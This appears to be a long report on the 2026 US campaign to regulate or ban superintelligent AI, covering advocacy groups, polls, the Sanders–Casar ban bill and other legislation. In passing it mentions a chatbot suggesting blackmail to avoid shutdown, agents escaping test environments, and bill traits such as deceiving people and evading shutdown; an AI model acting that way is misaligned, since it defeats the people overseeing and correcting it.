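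Not all messages about AI come from groups that worry about extinction. In September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a woman named Mariah wrote an open letter to Congress that cited the risk of extinction and asked for regulation. The letter, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, had 233 signatures when it appeared on Resistbot, a service that sends people's letters to officials. *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, from 5 Calls, reached people who also phone Congress about issues such as food stamps and public lands, and it mentioned electricity bills as well as humanity's survival. A congressional office that received more mail about AI that month would have struggled to tell how much of it the lobbying groups had inspired.

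### Volunteers who meet their own representatives

Voters who visit their member's office have an advantage over ControlAI's staff, because the member needs votes from the district. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* tells volunteers that every American citizen can ask for meetings with at least three congressional offices, and that those who do can have an outsized influence because so few people ask. PauseAI wants people to volunteer, but the point is sound. Many offices give constituents a meeting, usually 15 to 30 minutes with an aide.

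PauseAI US has set up more than 50 local groups in 25 states. PauseAI gives organisers a sample plan in which a local group tries to persuade its representative and senators to support a treaty halting frontier AI. The group aims to publish ten opinion pieces and letters in local newspapers, generate 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents, hold public events and meet the lawmakers' offices. An energetic group could produce about as many letters and calls in its district as ControlAI hopes to get there from a national list of 2 million, but most districts have no such group.

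The largest organised visit took place during PauseCon, a conference that PauseAI US held in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. The programme in PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* scheduled training for Sunday, meetings on Capitol Hill followed by a protest outside the Capitol for Monday, and any remaining meetings for Tuesday. Volunteers were to visit the offices of their own representative and both senators. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes the event as productive.

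Training matters because a volunteer can do harm with one false claim, and some of the material in circulation contains false claims. The volunteers' *Cheat Sheet* recommends Democracy in Practice, a set of training resources for people who meet legislators about existential risk, and advises accepting coffee if an aide offers it, since the aim is to build a relationship.

By April 2026, only about 2,000 ControlAI supporters had agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks, and dozens had attended trial events. The group says it now invites people to join local Citizens Chapters.

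Two newer organisations want a broader membership. Humans in Control is recruiting volunteers from both parties, forming chapters and giving talks in several states, and plans to approach candidates in the 2028 elections. Its talks cover jobs, scams, surveillance and child safety as well as AI that people can't control. Humans First holds small meetings, and one in New York in March 2026 drew nearly 75 people, including Trump supporters and environmentalists, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

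Street protests have been small. Nearly 200 people marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that month to demand a pause. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. He may well have been right, but Green-Lowe had thought a unilateral moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

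### Sponsored videos, a film and a book

ControlAI has reached far more viewers through other channels than through its own. The videos on its YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with another channel had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. By January 2026 the group had worked with creators on 14 videos, some without payment.

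Sponsoring a video reaches its audience but may not convince its presenter. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the reporters that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposite view seriously. His doubts may help ControlAI a little, because viewers who know about them have less reason to think he was reading out a sponsor's opinion.

Other funders are paying people to make such videos. FLI has supported 30 projects through a programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley, recruits experienced creators and requires 60% of the content they make during the course to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation count towards that share, so the funding doesn't always go to warnings about extinction.

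Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views. The change was good marketing, but an aide who watches the video and then reads the paper may suspect that advocates have chosen other details for effect too.

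*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gave the cause a memorable title and gave journalists two authors to interview. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, may reach people who would never read the book. Its trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, some of which are surely repeat views.

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research appears in that trailer and in the widely watched video with Senator Sanders. The groups usually try to get voters to warn senators. The video matters to the campaign because Sanders passed a safety researcher's warning on to his own audience, which is far larger than ControlAI's mailing list.

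### FLI's alliance

In January 2026, FLI gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that they did not know who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, right-wing broadcasters and progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen companies come to dominate similar meetings. Nguyen put the meeting in early January, but FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the dates as 26–28 January, which is more likely to be right because FLI organised the meeting.

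FLI had tried the idea at an earlier meeting in Manhattan, and some of the principles were drafted before the New Orleans meeting. Participants there voted on the principles, and each won at least 94% approval. FLI published the declaration, which contains 33 principles, on 4 March. They include denying AI legal personhood, labelling bots so that people know when they are dealing with one, and holding executives criminally liable if they are responsible for some serious harms, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed the declaration, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Ralph Nader.

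Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, said her union could put only so much pressure on Congress by itself, but lawmakers would become nervous if other unions, religious groups and some of its usual opponents made the same demand. This theory is reasonable because members of both parties worry about attacks from their own side, which Republicans can answer by pointing to Bannon and Democrats by pointing to the unions.

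FLI also paid for advertising. Its Protect What's Human campaign began on 9 February with a budget of up to $8 million for Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. About $1.2 million was for television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). One advertisement praises the hands that built America and argues that a machine cannot "take pride in a hard day's work or teach a son right from wrong" (quoted in Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, 2026). FLI is a charity, so it could not tell viewers whom to vote for, but all five states were electing a senator that November.

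ControlAI keeps to a narrow message and would not have written that advertisement. FLI is betting that parents angry about chatbots can become allies on extinction risk. Extinction motivated people least in the British trial, which supports FLI's choice of subject but doesn't show that such parents go on to support a ban on superintelligence.

The alliance met in public at the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI held in a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026. Nearly 300 people attended, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The audience and speakers included actors, clergy and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Common Dreams (2026) reported that the scheduled speakers included senators from both parties and the head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

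Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and wanted nearly opposite policies toward China. Sanders asked for a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was ready, a ban on superintelligence, and a treaty between Trump and Xi. Bannon wanted to cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and send home Chinese nationals in American laboratories. He also told the audience, "We're not doomers." The United States probably could not negotiate Sanders's treaty while carrying out Bannon's policy.

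CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican representative from Texas, said his constituents complained about noise from data centres and competition for water, and were also anxious about their children's future. Free-market friends in his party had scolded him for raising such questions. Roy suspected that the AI executives calling for caution might want a monopoly, so his message differed from that of the safety groups. But an event like this lets a Republican disagree with Trump alongside others. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax the day before.

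The timing helped to draw attention to the assembly. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown that weekend. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. So much else was happening that her support can't confidently be attributed to the event.

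### What Americans tell pollsters

Advocates bring polls to meetings to show members of Congress that supporting them is politically safe. FLI paid for one to accompany its declaration. For that poll, Tavern Research asked 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 to choose between pairs of opposing statements, according to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). CBS News, which has no stake in the campaign, ran its own poll in May. The 97% figure that volunteers quote comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security. Quotation marks below indicate exact wording.

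| Poll | Who paid | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project | Whether AI needs rules | 97% agreed |
| Tavern Research, February 2026 | FLI | "Humanity must remain in control of AI" | 83% agreed |
| Tavern Research, February 2026 | FLI | Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI | 77% agreed |
| CBS News, May 2026 | CBS News | Effect of AI on the number of jobs | 65% expected fewer |
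| CBS News, May 2026 | CBS News | Whether the federal government will make sure AI is used appropriately | 67% said probably or certainly not |

None of these questions was about whether AI might cause human extinction. A voter can want people to remain in control of AI for other reasons, such as harm to a teenager who used a chatbot, or a lender using an algorithm to refuse someone a loan.

FLI's method probably raised its numbers too. Respondents had to choose between two statements, so the result depends on how attractive the alternative was, and few people would choose to give up control of AI. The February poll is good evidence that voters of both parties like the declaration's principles, but weaker evidence that they would accept slower economic growth or higher prices to get them.

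Sanders went further that September, saying a recent poll showed that Americans "overwhelmingly want to ban artificial super intelligence" and to pause AI development until there are clear safety standards, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He did not name the poll in that statement. His claim might be right, but an advocate should find the question respondents were asked before repeating the claim to an aide, since a pause until there are standards and a permanent ban are different proposals.

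The best evidence about extinction itself is less encouraging for ControlAI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The foundation presumably hoped for the opposite result, which makes this one more credible. People who rank a danger last may still think it is real, but they are less likely to write to a senator about it. One of ControlAI's conditions for its plan to succeed is that extinction risk becomes one of the ten most important issues for Americans.

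In the CBS poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that the federal government would make sure AI is used properly. This is another difficulty for anyone who wants a ban, because the federal government would have to negotiate and enforce the treaty.

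## From briefings to bills

Sanders worked up to a ban on superintelligence in stages. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a halt to building data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Bills often open with "findings", a list of facts meant to justify them. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sanders's office, includes findings that quote forecasts by industry leaders such as Demis Hassabis and Bill Gates, and cite two FLI texts, a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The bill therefore drew on advocates' texts, although ControlAI thinks a data-centre moratorium is the wrong policy.

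On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* names Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among the House bill's original backers.

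### What counts as superintelligence

The bill would ban any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan's (2026) account of the bill text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed the wording between their first summary and their release of 23 September, three weeks later. The table compares the summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with the release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

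| Subject | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Abilities that "match or exceed" human ones | Abilities that exceed human ones |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Threat to humanity | Disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Destruction or disempowerment, including by overthrowing the federal government |
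| Easily modified systems | Covered | Not mentioned |

The most important change was dropping "match". AI that merely equals people is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and several companies are trying to sell it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Sanders and Casar's first wording would arguably have banned it. Dropping "undermining" also helped, because someone could accuse any chatbot that spreads political lies of undermining a government. The omission of the words about easy modification may matter less, since a one-sentence description can leave out something that the bill keeps.

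But the bill reaches much further than either definition. It also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Del Schlangen sets this out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). His article, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and a Chinese-language report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, each describe some of them. The six appear to be the ability to:

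- automate or greatly speed up AI research
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions
- evade shutdown
- carry out unauthorised cyberattacks

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these abilities, including for a company's internal use. Schlangen argues that this would outlaw the leading models now in use. The sponsors' own release is good evidence for his view, because they wrote in it that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The ability to deceive seems to cover even more systems, since any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie.

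A supporter could reply that Congress should ban models with these abilities, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A model good enough to help find a drug can probably also help with AI research. Sanders and Casar could fix much of this problem by setting a level of ability at which each trait becomes illegal, but someone would then have to measure each model's abilities.

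The bill is also hard to reconcile with advocates' claim to Congress that AI is grown, not built. If engineers can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, a company might discover a forbidden trait only after breaking the law by creating it. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and a prosecutor could argue that anyone who trains a very large model knows the risk. On that reading, the bill would amount to a ban on new frontier models. ControlAI might welcome that, but the bill's sponsors should say openly that it would have this effect.

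### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would separately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning any system whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the estimate includes only the active ones.

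*Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo, which Jeff Bezos unveiled on 1 December, has 55 billion active parameters. A model that size would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations when trained on about 30 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 55 billion)). Some developers already train on that much text, so the pause would cover models well short of the frontier. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which makes sense because better methods let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations.

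During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not release those they had finished. Models already on the market could stay if they had none of the six forbidden traits. Read literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault, unless the bill makes an exception.

The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. That could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened within four months of the law that created it, but it mostly combined existing agencies, while this department would have to hire experts whom AI companies pay far more. The president would appoint its head, so a president who disliked regulation could delay the rules, although this would prolong the pause, which that president would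 presumably dislike even more.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. CAIP's model bill would have let a small federal office block a release, and Sanders and Casar would give much the same power to a cabinet department. By contrast, Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, The Standard reported.

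Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside a company. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and assets, and the government could dissolve it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors say that 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but federal law sets a higher minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon. Unlike making an atomic weapon, training a model with a forbidden trait could happen by accident.

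The international part of the bill is more modest. It would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through international agreements, export controls and work with allies. The new department would work on this with the State Department. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of CAIP's draft, had complained that the draft had no plan for diplomacy and did not mention China. Sanders and Casar avoid that complaint, but Congress can't make China agree to anything, and their pause would bind American companies first. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

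### ControlAI's part in the drafting

TIME reported on 8 September that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". Wired reported the next day that the group's American division had "provided input" on the bill from Sanders and Casar.

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the group drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, agreed to propose it on 8 September, and he thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that bills individual MPs propose without government support seldom become law but can draw attention to an issue.

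"Consulted" could mean anything from a phone call to several pages of text. By April 2026, ControlAI had drafted its own American bill and shared it with congressional offices, but how much of that draft Sanders and Casar used isn't public. The wording gives some clues.

Both bills restrict superintelligence and its precursors, and both combine a domestic ban with efforts to seek an international one. ControlAI also prefers to define superintelligence by the power it would have over people. Its earlier proposal with Sobel, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines it as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The part of the American definition about disempowering humanity is similar.

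The comparison with human ability probably came from Congress. Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier. Their definition of superintelligence, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also covers AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the abilities it lists. Sanders and Casar used the same phrase in their first summary.

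Critics cited that phrase when they argued that the ban would protect Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, but the phrase was already in a bill by two senators with no obvious reason to help the company. ControlAI might have influenced them too, but it had begun briefing Congress only a few months before they introduced their bill. Copying from an older bill is a much simpler explanation for the wording.

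ControlAI's summary of its British bill doesn't mention a general pause or a new government department. PauseAI US had been asking for a pause, and CAIP for a regulator with power over releases. The American bill therefore combines the demands of several groups, though they may not all have contributed to it. It also fits poorly with ControlAI's usual advice to keep the message narrow, because a senator who wants to ban superintelligence must also vote for a cabinet department.

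Outside groups often help write bills. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on banks' derivatives trading. Congressional offices have small staffs and ask outsiders for draft text, as Orpheus found in 2023. Each chamber also employs lawyers who turn a member's ideas into legal language, so other people usually work on a bill even if it starts with a lobbyist.

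No rule requires a sponsor to say who helped with a bill. If ControlAI lobbied for this bill in September, its lobbying report for that quarter should list the bill, but the report need not include the wording ControlAI suggested. Sanders and Casar did not mention ControlAI in their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Sanders), or in their release three weeks later.

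The bill's sponsors should have mentioned ControlAI's advice. Voters have a fair interest in knowing when a group has written its own version of a bill and then advised on the sponsors' version, especially if the group doesn't publish its donors. Sponsors needn't list everyone who comments on a draft, which would be tedious and tell voters little. Openness would have done Sanders very little harm, since Sobel thanked ControlAI by name and hardly anyone seems to have thought less of him for it. Instead, Americans learned about the advice from journalists, and some critics took that as evidence of a secret. ControlAI itself behaved fairly well, because it publicised its British bill and describes advising on legislation as part of its job.

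### The narrower bills

Most AI bills in Congress are unrelated to extinction. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (August 2026), for example, includes the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which deals with digital impersonation. The proposals below come closer to what the groups in this campaign want, but Congress had not enacted any of them by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main names | What it would do | Progress |
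|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, create a department | In committee in both chambers |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require federal testing of advanced AI | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks | Text published |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler | Have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines | Announced in September |
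| Kill switch bill | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Provide for shutting down dangerous AI | Proposed in the House |
| Text on nuclear and biological threats | Klobuchar, Cruz, John Thune | Address such threats from AI | Under discussion in September |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act has the clearest support from the groups. PauseAI volunteers asked for it in their meetings on Capitol Hill, and the AI Policy Network listed it among the bills it lobbied on. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the ban. A model of Ergo's size would need about 300 trillion tokens of training data to exceed 10^26 operations. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme would assess whether a system could work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people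 in most domains, and change itself to escape control.

Developers that didn't comply would face fines of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company spending tens of billions on AI could treat as a cost of doing business. The bill would be more useful for the evidence it produced. Congress has so far had to rely on companies, non-profits and whistleblowers to learn what the most powerful models can do, and compulsory tests would give it a source of its own. Hawley and Blumenthal come from different parties, but the Senate had not debated the bill by June 2026.

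The FRONTIER Act takes a regulator's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has published the text, and its file name suggests that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was also involved. *The Frontier Act* defines risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits exceed its remaining catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. *The Great American AI Act*, an earlier discussion draft from Trahan's office, contains nearly the same definition.

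Whether a model passes this test depends almost entirely on how likely someone thinks it is to cause extinction. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans. That is 34,000 expected deaths, not far below the number killed on American roads in a year, and a very useful model might still pass. At a 10% chance, expected deaths rise to 34 million and no model could pass, while at zero nearly every model would. Congress would be leaving officials to judge how likely extinction is, a question on which Evan Hubinger disagrees with the many computer scientists who think the warnings are overblown.

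Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Lawler, a New York Republican, released the Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Common Dreams reported. The bill relies on voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Such guidelines are easy for members of different parties to agree on, but companies under competitive pressure can easily ignore them.

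Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the kill switch bill, which goes by more than one name in press coverage. The British amendment with the same nickname would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI has gladly supported the amendment, although it falls far short of a ban.

Klobuchar and Cruz's text had the best prospects in September, partly because it involved Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, who controlled what came to a vote there. That month, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills after agents escaped from companies' test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By December, neither effort had changed the law.

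Support for the ban itself came partly from inside the industry. An OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, and a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, publicly endorsed it, and the Los Angeles Times reported that other employees of AI companies had also signed on. Some advocates had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Congressional offices that ask other groups about the bill will therefore find disagreement even among people who share the main concern behind it.

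Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI. The day before, the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes.

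This seems more promising than the full ban. It needs no new department, and it addresses the way many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive. At the end of November even Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. But when asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to his September bill, and Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Programmers at every AI company already use AI to write code, so a skinny bill would have to specify how much of the work AI may do before a company breaks the law, which is probably the hardest part to draft.

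### The fight over state laws

While they waited for Congress to pass a law, the groups also worked to stop it from overriding laws the states had passed, which is known as preemption. AI companies dislike having to follow different rules in different states, and many Republicans agree with them.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. ARI and Encode opposed it, and Encode spent $50,000 on federal lobbying that spring, while Congress was debating it. Many others also opposed it, including state attorneys general, child-safety campaigners and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backed out of a compromise with Cruz at the last moment, which did more to decide the vote than anything the extinction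 groups did.

Supporters of preemption kept trying. A September 2025 House bill proposed a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws, and by December the House had sent it to a dozen committees, according to CongressDocket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). It has gone no further. Republican leaders also considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up. On 11 December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A Senate bill introduced six days later, described in BillTrack50's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), would bar federal spending on carrying out the order, but it has not left committee either.

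These groups care about state laws because they have had more success in the states than in Congress. Encode helped sponsor California's 2025 law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. If Congress overrode such laws without replacing them, the companies would have fewer duties than before the lobbying began.

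Blackburn's own proposal is a harder case because it offers something in return. Its title refers to ending "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", and its initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. The proposal includes an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, which would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as AI escaping human control, according to a summary from her office. The programme closely resembles the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The proposal would also impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

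A group worried only about extinction might reasonably trade some state laws for compulsory federal tests, because one state can't control what a company builds in another. ARI and the other signatories of the September 2026 letter to the Senate asked for both federal standards and state laws. That is a sensible opening position, and it keeps their coalition together, because consumer groups have no reason to give up state laws for a testing programme aimed at superintelligence. It will be harder to maintain if Republicans make preemption of state laws a condition of their votes.

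### The votes after November

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day 1". By the end of the month she was saying, in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, that action "can't wait until 2027". It almost certainly will have to, because Republicans control both chambers until January and chair the two committees that have the bill, Senate Commerce (chaired by Cruz) and House Oversight.

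On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and told his colleagues that voters had responded well to candidates who opposed its advance. Many had, but not necessarily because of superintelligence. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters decided about 45 local ballot measures on data centres that November and passed some 33 restrictive ones, mostly because they were worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A member who won by opposing a data centre might still vote against a ban on superintelligence.

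Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, presumably counting independents such as Sanders who vote with them. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would then need if every Democrat votes for it, and if ten Democratic senators and 30 Democratic representatives vote against it.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if Democrats are united | Republicans needed with those defections |
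|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 | 14 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 21 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 61 |

The defections are only an example, but some are likely on a bill that would pause the country's most valuable industry. House Democrats could lose 41 of their members and still pass the ban without any Republican votes. It would then probably fail in the Senate. A majority of senators could bypass the filibuster by changing the Senate's rules, but they could not change the two-thirds vote that the Constitution requires to override a veto. As long as Trump opposes binding rules, the ban needs votes from a quarter of Republican senators even if no Democrat defects.

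A narrow bill on biological weapons or self-improving AI has a better chance of becoming law, because it could win the four Republican votes it needs in the Senate and Trump might not think it worth a veto. Members could also attach it to the annual defence bill. The ban's sponsors can expect smaller gains, such as hearings, because Cruz will no longer be able to keep their bill off the Commerce Committee's schedule. Sanders and Casar will first have to reintroduce the bill after the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

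## How members of both parties came to speak of extinction

In May 2023 a senator read out Sam Altman's warning about the end of humanity and took it to be about jobs. By September 2026 dozens of members of Congress were demanding a response to researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. Some had changed their minds since 2023, while others were using stronger words for worries they had held for years.

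A member of Congress who calls AI an existential threat may believe that it could kill everyone, but may also be repeating what a scientist said or thinking of cyberattacks and biological weapons. ControlAI needs members who themselves believe that AI could cause human extinction.

### An answer about jobs

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired. Blumenthal quoted a line Altman had written years earlier, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal said his own biggest nightmare was the effect on jobs, and suggested that Altman might have had that in mind. Altman's answer was about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant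 harm to the world, but he still didn't mention extinction.

Republicans on the subcommittee used more dramatic language. Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the reforms they would want. The witnesses talked about licences and testing but did not address his assumption.

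Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had written in January that AI freaked him out, signed it. In July, Blumenthal held another hearing, with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Ten weeks earlier he had spoken of jobs, but this time he raised human extinction himself, as a threat that many experts had mentioned. This was two years before ControlAI began briefing Congress.

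That September, senators met technology executives behind closed doors. Hawley stayed away in protest at the private format. The senators hoped to pass a bipartisan law within a year, which AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence* called potentially impossible, and no law passed in that time.

### The doubts of 2024

By the following spring, the alarm had faded. Lieu, now helping to lead a House task force on AI, told Politico that perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but that he "would need something beyond that to do legislation". He wanted to know which harm a law would prevent.

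The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte of California, thought his colleagues had become more realistic. He accepted that AI could do serious damage, but said this did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". He called compulsory licences for frontier models "the wrong path". By then he had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, who opposed strict rules. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, told Politico that the more people learned about some of the models, the more comfortable they were with the modest steps the government had already taken.

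Lieu's question was fair, because the statement he had signed the year before includes no account of how AI could cause extinction, and a legislator has to write down what a law forbids. Mitt Romney and three other senators offered an answer in April 2024 by proposing federal oversight to stop AI from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. People would be responsible for such dangers, and Congress already had committees and agencies that dealt with them. An AI that escaped human control did not fit any of those categories.

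### The China committee hears about superintelligence

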